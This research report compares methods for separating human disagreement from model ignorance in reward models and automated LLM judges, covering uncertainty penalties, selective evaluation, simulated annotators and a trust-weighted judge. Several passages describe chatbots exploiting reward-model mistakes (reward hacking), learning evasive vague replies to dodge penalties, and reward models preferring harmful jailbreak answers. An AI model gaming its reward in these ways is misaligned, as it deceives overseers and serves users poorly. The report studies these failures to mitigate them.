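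The labels also contain no human disagreement. Each labelling model gave each response a single score, and the researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. For a response in the middle range, a network that learned to predict the labels perfectly would put q₁ at 100% and q₂ at 0%. The threshold labels would therefore push the spread towards zero, even if the public were sharply divided. Only the preference votes would push it up, and in PersonalLLM those votes come from ten reward models instead of people. Fang and colleagues also discarded every pair with an exactly even vote, which removed some of the best examples of disagreement.

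A developer could avoid these problems by having several people rate each response against the thresholds. The spread would then describe human disagreement, but it wouldn't measure the reward model's ignorance. On an unfamiliar response, the spread could be small by accident, just as the pseudo-counts in Scruples could be large.

The network's ignorance can also inflate the spread. Suppose every panelist would put a response above both thresholds if a slang word means one thing, and below both if it means the other. A network that can't tell which meaning applies should predict 50% for each threshold. Then z₁ and z₂ are equal, and the formula for the spread divides by zero. Training would push the spread up without limit, although no panelists disagree.

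### Several models, each with a spread

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, measure disagreement and ignorance separately. Each of their reward models predicts a mean and a variance for several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and coherence, and the variances represent disagreement. They train three such models with different random seeds and use the largest difference between the models' rewards to measure ignorance.

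Suppose three models each give a response a mean of 3 and a spread of 2, so all three predict that people will disagree about it. For another response, their means are 1, 3 and 5, each with a spread of 0.1. Each model now predicts near-unanimity, but at most one can be close to the truth. The largest gap between the models' means is 0 for the first response and 4 for the second.

Lou and colleagues also describe a single measure meant to capture both kinds of uncertainty, the largest variance that any model reports. In this example it is 4 for the first response and 0.01 for the second, so it misses the ignorance completely. Adding the average variance to the variance of the means would include both kinds.

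The models' spreads may not measure disagreement well either. One way of training them draws a random score from the predicted bell curve and penalizes its squared distance from the annotator's score. On average, that loss is

(mean − annotator's score)² + spread².

In one of Lou and colleagues' training options, predicting a smaller spread always lowers the loss. If one annotator gives a response 1 and another gives it 5, the loss is lowest for a mean of 3 and a spread of zero. Their other option, fitting a bell curve by maximum likelihood, would correctly give a spread of 2. Bengs and colleagues found that training evidential networks also favors false certainty.

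Yet the first method was more accurate. Starting from two existing reward models, it scored 92.9% and 89.9% on RewardBench, compared with 91.7% and 87.6% for maximum likelihood. An otherwise identical model without a spread scored 92.0% and 88.3%. So higher accuracy is poor evidence that a reward model has learned how much people disagree.

The gap between models can also be too small. All three start from the same trained reward model, so they may share its mistakes. In Johnson and colleagues' image experiments, ensembles badly underestimated their own errors.

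### Putting all the disagreement in the labels

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses a different definition. It assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all the variation in people's choices. It therefore treats disagreement as noise in the labels, and any uncertainty about the reward itself as a lack of knowledge.

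Reporting a spread fits the distinction between the three example questions well. Each reward difference implies a share of people who prefer A, so uncertainty about the difference amounts to a second-order distribution over that share. Suppose a model gives both responses a reward of 0. If each reward has a margin of ±0.05, the share who prefer A lies between 47.5% and 52.5%, as on the split question. If the margin is ±3, the share could be anything from 0.2% to 99.8%, which is closer to the unanimous or unknown question.

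Lou and colleagues instead treat some of the disagreement as variation in the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference can come from a fixed reward difference of 0.41 or from a difference that averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Votes on that pair can't show which description is right. "Reward variance" may therefore mean disagreement in one paper and ignorance in another, so a developer has to check which before using it.

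*RewardUQ* tests four ways of estimating ignorance, including ensembles and a Bayesian method that estimates uncertainty about the weights in the model's last layer. None was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep most of the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained to predict rewards.

However, the ranking score used for this comparison partly undoes the separation. It counts a prediction as confident only if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. On the split question the rewards are nearly equal, so their intervals overlap even if the model's uncertainty about each reward is very small. This matters little on RewardBench, where each pair has a designated better response, but the score would penalize a model for correctly predicting an even split.

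### What an uncertainty penalty trains

Developers often lower uncertain rewards so that the chatbot doesn't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The kind of uncertainty they subtract affects what the chatbot learns.

If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the mean reward is 0.5 on all three example questions. The standard deviation of one person's answer is also 0.5 on each question, so subtracting it from the mean gives 0 for all three. Ignorance, measured as before by the standard deviation of the approval share, is about 0.02 on the split question, 0.5 on the unanimous one and 0.29 on the unknown one.

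| Question | Mean reward | After subtracting total uncertainty | After subtracting ignorance | After subtracting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.5 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Unanimous | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unknown | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Suppose the chatbot can always give a vague reply that earns a guaranteed 0.3. If the developer subtracts total uncertainty, the chatbot learns to be vague on all three questions. If the developer subtracts only ignorance, it learns to answer the split question and be vague on the other two. If the developer subtracts only disagreement, it learns to be vague on the split and unknown questions but to answer the unanimous one fully, even though everybody may reject that answer.

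The rules also respond differently to new evidence. If five of ten people approve on the unknown question, the standard deviation of the share falls to 0.14. The reward after subtracting ignorance rises to 0.36, and the chatbot starts to answer. The reward after subtracting total uncertainty stays at zero, and would even if a million people split evenly. A developer who used that rule could pay for any number of human answers on a divisive question without changing what the chatbot does.

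Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, penalizes both kinds of uncertainty by division. With the default settings, the rule is

adjusted value = mean value / (1 + ignorance + disagreement),

where ignorance is the standard deviation across five value estimates and disagreement is the standard deviation across three annotators' scores. Applied to the example questions, it gives 0.33 for the split question, 0.33 for the unanimous one and 0.29 for the unknown one. It therefore trains nearly the same caution in all three cases.

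Singha tested the rule mainly on small grids with traps, which were squares that rewarded the learning program but were bad for the real task. On the smallest grid, the program hit the trap about 16 times when there was no penalty, 9 times when the rule used only disagreement, 4 times when it used only ignorance, and almost never when it used both. Estimating the uncertainties without acting on them left the count at about 14.

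Singha takes these results as evidence that both penalties are necessary. But the annotators were simulated, and one gave much noisier scores at traps than elsewhere, so the setup itself made disagreement a warning sign. Human disagreement about a joke or a political question needn't mean that anything is wrong with the reward. The figures are also inconsistent. For the same 10-by-10 grid and stage of training, one table lists 10 trap visits under the rule and another lists 274.

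Division creates a further problem for reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and no uncertainty, while another has a reward of 2 and a combined uncertainty of 1.5. The adjusted values are 1 and 0.8, so the certain response ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from both rewards doesn't change the predicted preferences, but the adjusted values become −9 and −3.2, and the uncertain response ranks higher. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the value covers only positive values. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty instead of dividing avoids this problem.

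### Penalizing disagreement on purpose

A developer might still want to penalize disagreement, because in a mean score the mild satisfaction of many people can outweigh serious harm to a few. If a chatbot talks to millions of people, its developer has some reason to avoid responses that a minority finds intolerable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide the best evidence that such caution can work. They collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often a reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. They then judged each response by the first percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean. For a bell curve, the first percentile is the mean minus 2.33 times the spread.

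| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The penalty worked because the harmful answers scored well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Nearly everyone would want the chatbot to resolve this conflict between two sets of instructions in favour of safety. It doesn't follow that the chatbot should avoid every response on which people's values differ.

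Fang and colleagues also found that selecting by lower percentiles produced better responses. But they measured quality with another reward model that gives each response a single score, so their result doesn't show that the people who would have objected were better off.

One argument against the penalty is that it makes a chatbot bland by discouraging clear answers to any question on which people have firm, opposing views. The vague replies that replace them may satisfy nobody. The penalty also gives more influence to whoever has the strongest feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators who learned of the rule could also exaggerate their objections to block responses they disliked.

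A spread also doesn't show whether the minority rated a response higher or lower than the majority did. Suppose one response gets a score of 0 from 80% of people and 5 from the rest, while another gets 2 from 80% and −3 from the rest. Both have a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, so a Gaussian model penalizes them equally, although only the second has a minority that objects. The categorical version can distinguish them because their first percentiles are 0 and −3. This may partly explain why it did better on jailbreaks.

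Whether the penalty protects minorities depends on which response counts as zero for everyone, and comparisons can't reveal that. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that 20% of students value the information at 10 points and the other 80% find it a nuisance worth −1. If leaving it out counts as zero, including it has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives −3.2, so the chatbot leaves the information out. If including it counts as zero, leaving it out has a mean of −1.2 and the same standard deviation, which gives −5.6, so the chatbot includes the information. Each student prefers the same response in both cases, but the penalty harms the poorer students in the first and helps them in the second.

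A developer who wants to protect a minority therefore needs people's ratings of each response, and preferably a record of who gave them. The developer should also set separate penalties for disagreement and ignorance. The panel could help decide how much weight to give objectors, which is a question of values, but the penalty for ignorance should shrink as more people give their opinions.

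## Simulated annotators used to decide when a judge should abstain

A developer who doubts a prediction can also withhold it and ask people instead. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built this option into an automated judge that compares two responses. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold, an approach they call selective evaluation. The developer chooses how often those verdicts must agree with people, and the method searches for a threshold that guarantees that level of agreement.

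### Setting the threshold

The developer needs comparisons that people have already judged, 500 in the main experiments. They start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with the human label on the cases above it. Because this count comes from a sample, they calculate a 90% confidence upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They keep lowering the threshold as long as the upper limit stays within the allowed rate.

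Suppose the target is 85% agreement, which allows 15% disagreement. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 of the 200 cases above a threshold, the observed rate is 10% and the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 26, the observed rate of 13% is still below 15%, but the upper limit is nearly 17%, so the threshold fails and the search stops.

When a model isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and tested this cascade on ChatArena, a set of real chatbot conversations in which one person has chosen the better response. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade gave verdicts on 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. Agreement reached the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test cases, in line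 with the 90% guarantee. When the researchers chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone, with no upper limit, agreement reached the target only 54.4% of the time.

### Five imitated annotators

The method works with many kinds of confidence score, but with a poor score the judge must withhold most of its verdicts. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 greatly overestimated how often people would agree with it. Their remedy, Simulated Annotators, gives the model five past choices by one annotator and has it predict that annotator's next choice. It does this for five annotators and averages the predictions. The judge's confidence is the average probability of the favoured response, so it is high only if the simulated annotators mostly agree.

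They also tried two variations. In one, they replaced each annotator's choices with the majority's, so the five prompts differed only in which examples they contained. In the other, they replaced the choices with coin flips. The table shows GPT-4's results on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot requests, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. "Ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

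| Source of confidence | AlpacaEval: calibration error | AlpacaEval: ranking | TL;DR: calibration error | TL;DR: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random choices | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority choices | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
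| Five prompts, individual choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Simulated Annotators cut the calibration error on AlpacaEval from 0.217 to 0.095. Random choices cut it to 0.113, achieving 85% of the improvement. That 85% can't come from imitating anyone's preferences, because random choices contain no information about them. On TL;DR, random choices account for 75% of the improvement.

Random examples may shift the model's predictions in different directions, making its average prediction less extreme on cases where it is easily swayed. It might be easily swayed because it lacks information or because the two responses are about equally good. Lowering an overconfident judge's confidence on every case would also reduce its calibration error, but would not show which verdicts to trust.

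The ranking scores are better evidence that human choices help. On TL;DR, random choices barely improved the ranking, while real ones raised it from 0.731 to 0.755. But majority choices did exactly as well as individual ones, so there is little sign that the differences between annotators mattered. Jung and colleagues conclude that simulating diverse preferences helps, but the spread among the five simulated annotators may mostly reflect the model's sensitivity to its prompt. A more direct test would compare the variance of the predictions with the variance of people's answers, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) proposes.

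### What the judge withholds

Jung and colleagues also checked whether the judge abstains where people disagree. They had three to five people judge each of 600 ChatArena comparisons and measured the share who chose the more popular response. With a 90% target, this share averaged 0.902 on the comparisons the judge evaluated and 0.815 on those where it abstained. The two groups of comparisons didn't differ significantly in superficial features such as the relative length of the responses. Jung and colleagues consider the result a success because the judge tends to abstain on the more subjective comparisons.

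However, 0.815 is fairly high agreement. Even an evenly divided population would average between 0.69 and 0.75, because small panels usually produce a majority by chance. We'd expect an average of 0.815 if 75% to 80% of people preferred the same response on every withheld item, or if 60% to 75% of the withheld items divided people evenly and everyone agreed on the rest. In the second case, one human answer would have settled each of the items everyone agreed on.

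In the paper's examples, the judge abstained on one pair of summaries although 75% of the annotators agreed, and gave a verdict on another pair where only 60% agreed.

The comparison therefore shows that abstention is related to disagreement, but not whether it is related to ignorance. To find out, a developer could take items on which people agree equally often and check whether the judge's predicted shares are less accurate where its confidence is lower. This would take more than five people per item, or pairs of answers to many items.

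### Why the guarantee survives, and what the mixing costs

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the confidence score means. The score only determines which cases the judge answers, and the human labels show how often those answers are wrong. If disagreement among panelists and the simulator's own uncertainty both lower the score, the judge abstains for both reasons, but the error rate on the cases it answers can still be measured.

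*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* objects that the method assumes higher confidence always means a lower risk of disagreement, which may not be true. It trains a separate confidence estimator instead. The assumption matters more for coverage than for validity. When the developer tests a fixed list of thresholds from highest to lowest, the chance of wrongly passing the first unsafe one is at most 10%, whatever the risk at later thresholds. But if confidence ranks the verdicts poorly, the search may stop early and leave many good verdicts unused.

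Mixing the two uncertainties also wastes human answers. Suppose a judge withholds 400 comparisons, all at 50% confidence. People are evenly divided on 200 of them. On the other 200 everyone agrees, but the judge can't predict which response they prefer. Asking five people about each comparison would take 2,000 answers. If the judge could tell the two groups apart, it could report the split on the first and ask one person about each comparison in the second, which would take only 200 answers. Lail sends items to people in order of ignorance, which would put the second group first.

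Mixing the two also affects the accepted verdicts. Suppose 85% of people agree with each of one judge's 100 verdicts, while everyone agrees with 85 of another judge's 100 verdicts and rejects the other 15. Both judges meet an 85% target on average, but the second has made 15 serious mistakes, each of which a single human answer would have prevented.

Agreement with people doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one of the paper's examples, the judge and all the human annotators preferred a long answer about Nikola Tesla to a very short one, although the long answer called him "she".

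### When to give a verdict, report a split or ask

A judge that estimates disagreement and ignorance separately could choose a different action for each combination of the two. The choice also depends on whether the developer wants the distribution of opinions or only the majority's verdict. Where the table gives two possible shares, they are equally likely.

| Disagreement | Ignorance | Share who prefer A | Best chance of matching one person | Target: distribution | Target: majority verdict |
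|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 95% | 95% | Give the verdict | Give the verdict |
| High | Low | 60% | 60% | Report the split | Give the verdict |
| Low | High | 0% or 100% | 50% | Ask one person | Ask one person |
| High | High | 30% or 70% | 50% | Ask several people, then report the split | Ask several people, then give the verdict |

A judge that answers only when it is at least 85% confident of matching one person's choice would abstain in all of the last three cases. In the last one, a majority vote of 15 people would pick the more popular response 95% of the time.

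Which uncertainty matters also depends on the target. If the judge's second-order distribution is Beta(20,5), the share of people who prefer A could easily be anywhere from 63% to 93%, but there is a 99.9% chance that A has the majority. A developer who needs the share should ask more people, while one who needs only the majority verdict can stop. On the split question, the judge's estimate of the share is uncertain by only about 3 points, but either side could have the majority. Finding out which side does would hardly increase the number of people satisfied, so declaring a tie makes more sense.

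Jung and colleagues use the majority vote as the human label where they have several annotations. If 60% of the population prefers A, a judge that picks A will match the majority of five annotators only 68% of the time. The panel would need 27 people for the judge to reach 85%. On ChatArena, which has one label per item, the judge could match only 60% of the labels on such items. A judge can therefore miss an agreement target even when its estimate of the population's preferences is exactly right.

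Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) argue in *Crowd-Calibrator* that a classifier should abstain on highly subjective inputs, treating disagreement itself as a reason to withhold a label. Their method estimates how a crowd would label a text and withholds the classifier's label if its predicted distribution is too far from the crowd's. Under this rule, a classifier that correctly predicts an even split would still give a label, so they also tried adding the entropy of the classifier's prediction to the distance. Their method was competitive with standard ways of deciding when to abstain on hate speech, and did better than them on inferences between sentences.

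A judge can reasonably abstain on divisive items when its verdict triggers an all-or-nothing action, such as deleting a post, but whoever then receives the post needs a rule for handling it.

Wang and colleagues follow the table more closely in their model of facial expressions. They combine predicted disagreement with the pseudo-count total, video quality and the stability of the prediction across parts of the clip. When the model answered 80% of clips, its error rate was 19.4% with this combination, 22.2% with predicted disagreement alone and 21.5% with ordinary confidence. They explain that predicted disagreement alone also rejects clips that people disagree about but the model predicts well. In one example, the combined rule accepts a clear clip with divided votes, and the model predicts a similar split.

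But they fitted the rule to errors against the majority vote, and a higher disagreement estimate can never lower the risk it estimates. The rule may therefore still reject some splits that the model predicted correctly.

### Scores that fail when several answers are valid

To use the four-way table, a judge needs a way to measure its ignorance. Researchers usually test such measures on factual questions with one right answer, where disagreement is zero. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested whether these measures still work on questions with several valid answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They estimated the true distribution over the answers from how often English Wikipedia mentions each one in connection with the question, and measured a model's error as the divergence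 between its prediction and that distribution.

The table shows the probability that a score correctly identifies which of two questions has the larger error, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, except in the ensemble row, where it covers two combinations of three models. TriviaQA questions have one answer, while MAQA and AmbigQA questions can have several.

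| Measure of uncertainty | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of one model's answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Neural network reading internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

A spread-out prediction may be exactly right when a question has several valid answers, but it must be partly wrong when there is only one, because it gives some probability to wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of a single predicted distribution can tell these cases apart, as the split and unanimous questions illustrate. The proof also covers Simulated Annotators, because the method averages its five predictions into one before calculating confidence.

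On the most ambiguous questions, several scores did worse than chance. The model's error on these questions tended to be larger when its uncertainty was low, meaning that it concentrated on one answer.

Tomov and colleagues also prove that a large disagreement within an ensemble doesn't imply a large error. If half of the models are certain of A and the other half of B, their average is still exactly right when people are evenly divided. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a measure of ignorance should predict the average size of errors, and it can do that without identifying every lucky guess. The near-chance results are more worrying, although they come from an ensemble of only three models.

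The results may not carry over to panels. Wikipedia counts measure how often people write about an answer, not how many would choose it, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models converge on these counts. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that an uncertainty score tested on trivia will work on matters of opinion. The paper recommends training models to represent uncertainty explicitly, and cites work by Johnson and colleagues and by Ahdritz and colleagues on learning from several answers per question.

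### Models that agree where people don't

In a related test on images, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared the uncertainty of eight vision models trained on single labels with human votes on CIFAR-10H and FER+. All eight models predicted the same label even though the human annotators were not unanimous on 50.4% of all CIFAR-10H test images and 33.5% of all FER+ test images. A single model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+.

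The 50.4% figure exaggerates the problem. Each CIFAR-10H image has about 51 human labels, and one dissenting label is enough to count as disagreement. If annotators clicked the wrong answer 1% of the time, about 40% of clear images would have at least one dissenting label.

The correlations avoid this problem, and they show that ordinary confidence is a poor guide to human disagreement. They don't show that the models are bad at measuring their own ignorance. A good measure of ignorance shouldn't track disagreement closely, because a model can correctly predict that people are divided. Restricting the comparison to high-confidence images didn't help much either. Among CIFAR-10H images with an average confidence above 0.95, mean human disagreement was 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.075 for all the images.

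Whether it is a failure for models to agree where people don't depends on what the models are meant to predict. On CIFAR-10H, most of the models were wrong on only eight of the 5,044 images where they agreed and people didn't, so their confidence was justified for predicting a majority verdict. On FER+, where people label emotions, most of the models were wrong on 103 of 1,195 such images, or about 9%. Unanimous models would be misleading about the distribution of opinions on both datasets. Singh and Pakrashi note that training on single labels gives a model no information about ambiguity, so soft labels might have produced a different result.

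Language models may be better at this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human annotators. A developer could use disagreement among models to find divisive texts, but this would again mix disagreement among panelists with the simulator's own uncertainty, because models can also disagree about a text they don't understand.

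A developer also cannot rely on asking the judge why it is uncertain. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models say whether a question lacked a unique answer or was beyond their abilities. These categories only roughly match disagreement and ignorance, since a question can lack a unique answer because information is missing. Most models were better at recognizing questions without a unique answer than at recognizing their own limits. On questions that required knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 on the first task and 29.0 on the second.

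### Newer selective judges

Later work has improved the guarantees and the confidence scores, but it still mostly uses a single score. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders, averages the two probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as the uncertainty. This measure ranked verdicts better than Simulated Annotators in all six comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, it raised the ranking score from 0.600 to 0.777 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

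With the error rate limited to 10%, four judges answered between 43% and 58% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, and their average error rate stayed just under the limit. The method is less strict than the one in *Trust or Escalate*. If 200 calibration cases are above the threshold, it allows 19 errors, while *Trust or Escalate* allows about 14. However, its guarantee is weaker, because it holds on average over calibration sets instead of with 90% probability for the developer's own set.

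Averaging the two orders adds a third source of uncertainty to the score. A judge that gives response A a 90% chance when it comes first and 10% when it comes second gets the same maximum uncertainty as one that gives it 50% both times. The first judge is responding to the order, while the second may have correctly predicted an even split. Badshah and colleagues removed ties from their data, which probably excluded some comparisons where people had no clear preference.

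Other successors extend the guarantee to new settings. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two responses. With many responses, each gets only a small share of the judge's probability, and the second paper finds that higher confidence no longer reliably means more agreement with people.

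In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and reconsiders, and it abstains only if it is still uncertain. The paper applies this method to factual questions, where the judge's uncertainty often comes from missing knowledge. A search could also settle the unanimous question by revealing what the slang word means. It would do little for the unknown question, because no survey has asked about the practice. On the split question, the judge would remain at 50% however much it read. A judge with only one uncertainty score would then abstain on both the unknown and split questions, although only the unknown question needs more human answers.

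## An automated judge that estimates its ignorance of an expert pool

Lail, of the evaluation company Composo AI, adds a small statistical model to an ordinary language model so that the judge estimates disagreement and ignorance separately. The language model predicts what share of a pool of experts would give each label. The statistical model estimates how many human labels that prediction is worth, a number called the prediction's trust.

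### Trust measured in labels

Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of experts will approve of a response, and its trust is five. The prediction then counts as three approvals and two disapprovals, which gives Beta(3,2). If ten experts answer and three of them approve, adding their answers gives Beta(6,9):

| | Before | After ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order distribution | Beta(3,2) | Beta(6,9) |
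| Predicted approval | 60% | 40% |
| Standard deviation of the approval share | 20 points | 12 points |
| Total uncertainty | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Disagreement | 0.84 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Ignorance | 0.13 bits | 0.05 bits |

Total uncertainty doesn't change, although the judge now has three times as much evidence. With a trust of 50, the same ten answers would have lowered the prediction only to 55%.

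Lail sets the trust with a regression on items that already have some human labels. Its inputs include how much the prediction varies when the prompt is reworded, the judge's stated confidence, the number of labels the item has, and how similar the item is to other labelled items. The regression gives low trust to kinds of items where human labels scatter widely around the judge's predictions. It is fitted with the same Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood as Scruples, so items with a single label again contribute nothing to the fit. But the regression has only a few coefficients and the judge never changes, so the method works with a commercial model that the developer can't retrain.

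The regression takes similarity as an input, so it can assign less trust to an unfamiliar item if trust also falls as similarity decreases among the labelled items.

The regression can change how much weight a prediction gets, but not the prediction itself. If a judge overstated approval by 20 points on every item, the regression would give its predictions less weight, but every estimate would still start 20 points too high.

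Trust also has to do two jobs. For a yes/no question with predicted approval m, the variance of the unknown share is

m(1 − m) / (trust + number of real labels + 1).

The numerator is total uncertainty, measured as variance. With a trust of five and no real labels, ignorance is therefore one sixth of the total on every item, and disagreement is the other five sixths. As trust approaches zero, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to ignorance, which amounts to assuming that people will be unanimous. The formula therefore can't correctly represent the situation of a judge with no information about a divisive new practice.

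### What entropy leaves out

Developers often send the highest-entropy items to people. Entropy depends only on the predicted shares, so it doesn't reflect how much evidence supports them.

Suppose the judge predicts 60% approval for one item, the prediction counts as five labels, and 17 of 35 experts then approve the item. The distribution over its approval rate is Beta(20,20), and the next expert's answer has an entropy of 1 bit. For a second item, the judge predicts 80% approval, again counted as five labels, and no expert has answered yet. Its distribution is Beta(4,1), and the entropy is 0.72 bits. Ranking by entropy would send the first item to a 36th expert before the second item had been sent to any. But mutual information, the measure of ignorance used throughout this report, is 0.121 bits for the second item, nearly seven times the first item's 0.018.

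Choosing which examples people should label is called active learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) proposed using mutual information to make this choice and named the method BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". The disagreement is between hypotheses that are plausible under the model, not between people, so BALD favours questions like the unanimous one.

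Houlsby and colleagues showed that the entropy decomposition gives this score from the model's current posterior distribution, without updating the model for every candidate question and possible answer. They also explained that choosing by total entropy can fail in classification because it may keep selecting points with noisy labels, even if the model already has a good estimate of the noise.

Ranking by entropy and ranking by ignorance nearly agree when every item has the same amount of evidence. In Lail's simulation, whose data came from the statistical model itself, ranking by entropy did no worse than ranking by ignorance under that condition. It fell 35 percentage points short of the best possible error reduction when items differed only in their number of labels, which ranged from zero to ten.

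### Dice with known biases

Nobody knows the true shares of human opinion exactly, so Lail tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice. Each die stands for a pool of experts, and each roll stands for one expert's answer. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from no information to a strong account of the bias. The statistical model then received up to ten actual rolls per die.

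Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the die's true entropy and −0.12 with the error in the estimated shares. For estimated ignorance, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.66. As rolls came in, average ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052 in natural-log units, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.892.

This is good evidence that the two estimates measure different things, but giving the regression each die's description level made the test easier, because that level directly indicated which predictions were reliable. A developer with real questions would have to infer reliability from weaker signs, such as similarity to labelled items.

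Separating the judge's ignorance from the panel's disagreement also helped only modestly in finding errors, because total entropy already correlated with error at 0.57. This judge predicted equal chances for all three faces when it had no information, so a flat prediction usually meant ignorance. The dice results were inconclusive about whether ranking by ignorance picks better items to label. The estimated advantage over ranking by entropy was 6 percentage points, with an interval from −25 to 28.

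The judge's own statements of confidence were nearly useless. The error below is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Information about the die | Average error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(The paper gives both figures for the directional descriptions.)

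With no description, the judge may have confidently assumed that the die was fair. When it was told only that the die was weighted, it predicted just as badly but reported almost no confidence. Lail describes stated confidence as calibrated only near complete information, but 14.8 seems odd for a nearly perfect prediction. Overall, errors were larger when confidence was higher, and choosing the low-confidence dice for more rolls worked no better than choosing dice at random.

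Rewording the prompt didn't expose the problem either. With no description, the predicted probabilities varied by only 0.0002 between versions of the prompt.

A misleading confidence score can still help a regression if its errors are consistent. When Lail reversed the score in another simulation, the fitted coefficient changed sign, so the method kept its advantage of about 50 points over entropy. The advantage shrank to 3.6 points when confidence carried no information and nothing else indicated how the quality of predictions varied. Adding a moderately good measure of familiarity from a source other than the judge raised it to 23.5 points.

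The judge could also update its own prediction after seeing the rolls. Lail concludes that adding the rolls as counts works better, but the reported errors are about equal, at 0.258 for the judge's own update and 0.262 for the counts.

### Sentence pairs labelled by 100 people

The test on human opinion used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Nie, Zhou and Bansal took these from two older datasets for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), picking pairs on which only three of five annotators had chosen the majority label. In one pair, a person is gliding with a huge parachute. Half of the annotators thought it followed that the person was "falling to safety", and half thought this might or might not be true.

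With 100 labels, the majority changed on 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% of those from the other, so a divided panel of five can be unreliable. Nie and colleagues mixed in clear examples to catch careless workers and blocked anyone who got too many wrong. The remaining workers matched the expected answer on only about 92% of these examples, so some of the recorded disagreement is probably carelessness.

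Lail used 50 of each pair's labels for fitting and simulated purchases, and the other 50 to measure error. Each pair began with zero to ten visible labels. The judge's predictions missed the human shares by an average of 0.458 on the same 0-to-2 scale, while its stated confidence averaged 90.3 out of 100.

The regression estimated that nearly every prediction was worth about five labels, with most items between four and six. These estimates may be too high. Two sets of 50 labels differed by 0.158 on average, so a set of three should differ from a set of 50 by roughly 0.47, about as much as the judge did.

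Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, also arrive at a low number. They had 32 language models each choose a label for the ChaosNLI pairs and used the models' vote shares as the prediction. The prediction's squared error matched that of 2.3 human labels on pairs from one source and 3.75 on pairs from the other. They extrapolate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise these figures above 2.4 and 4.0. These figures can be compared with Lail's trust because, under the Dirichlet model, a prediction with a trust of five has the same expected squared error as a sample of five people.

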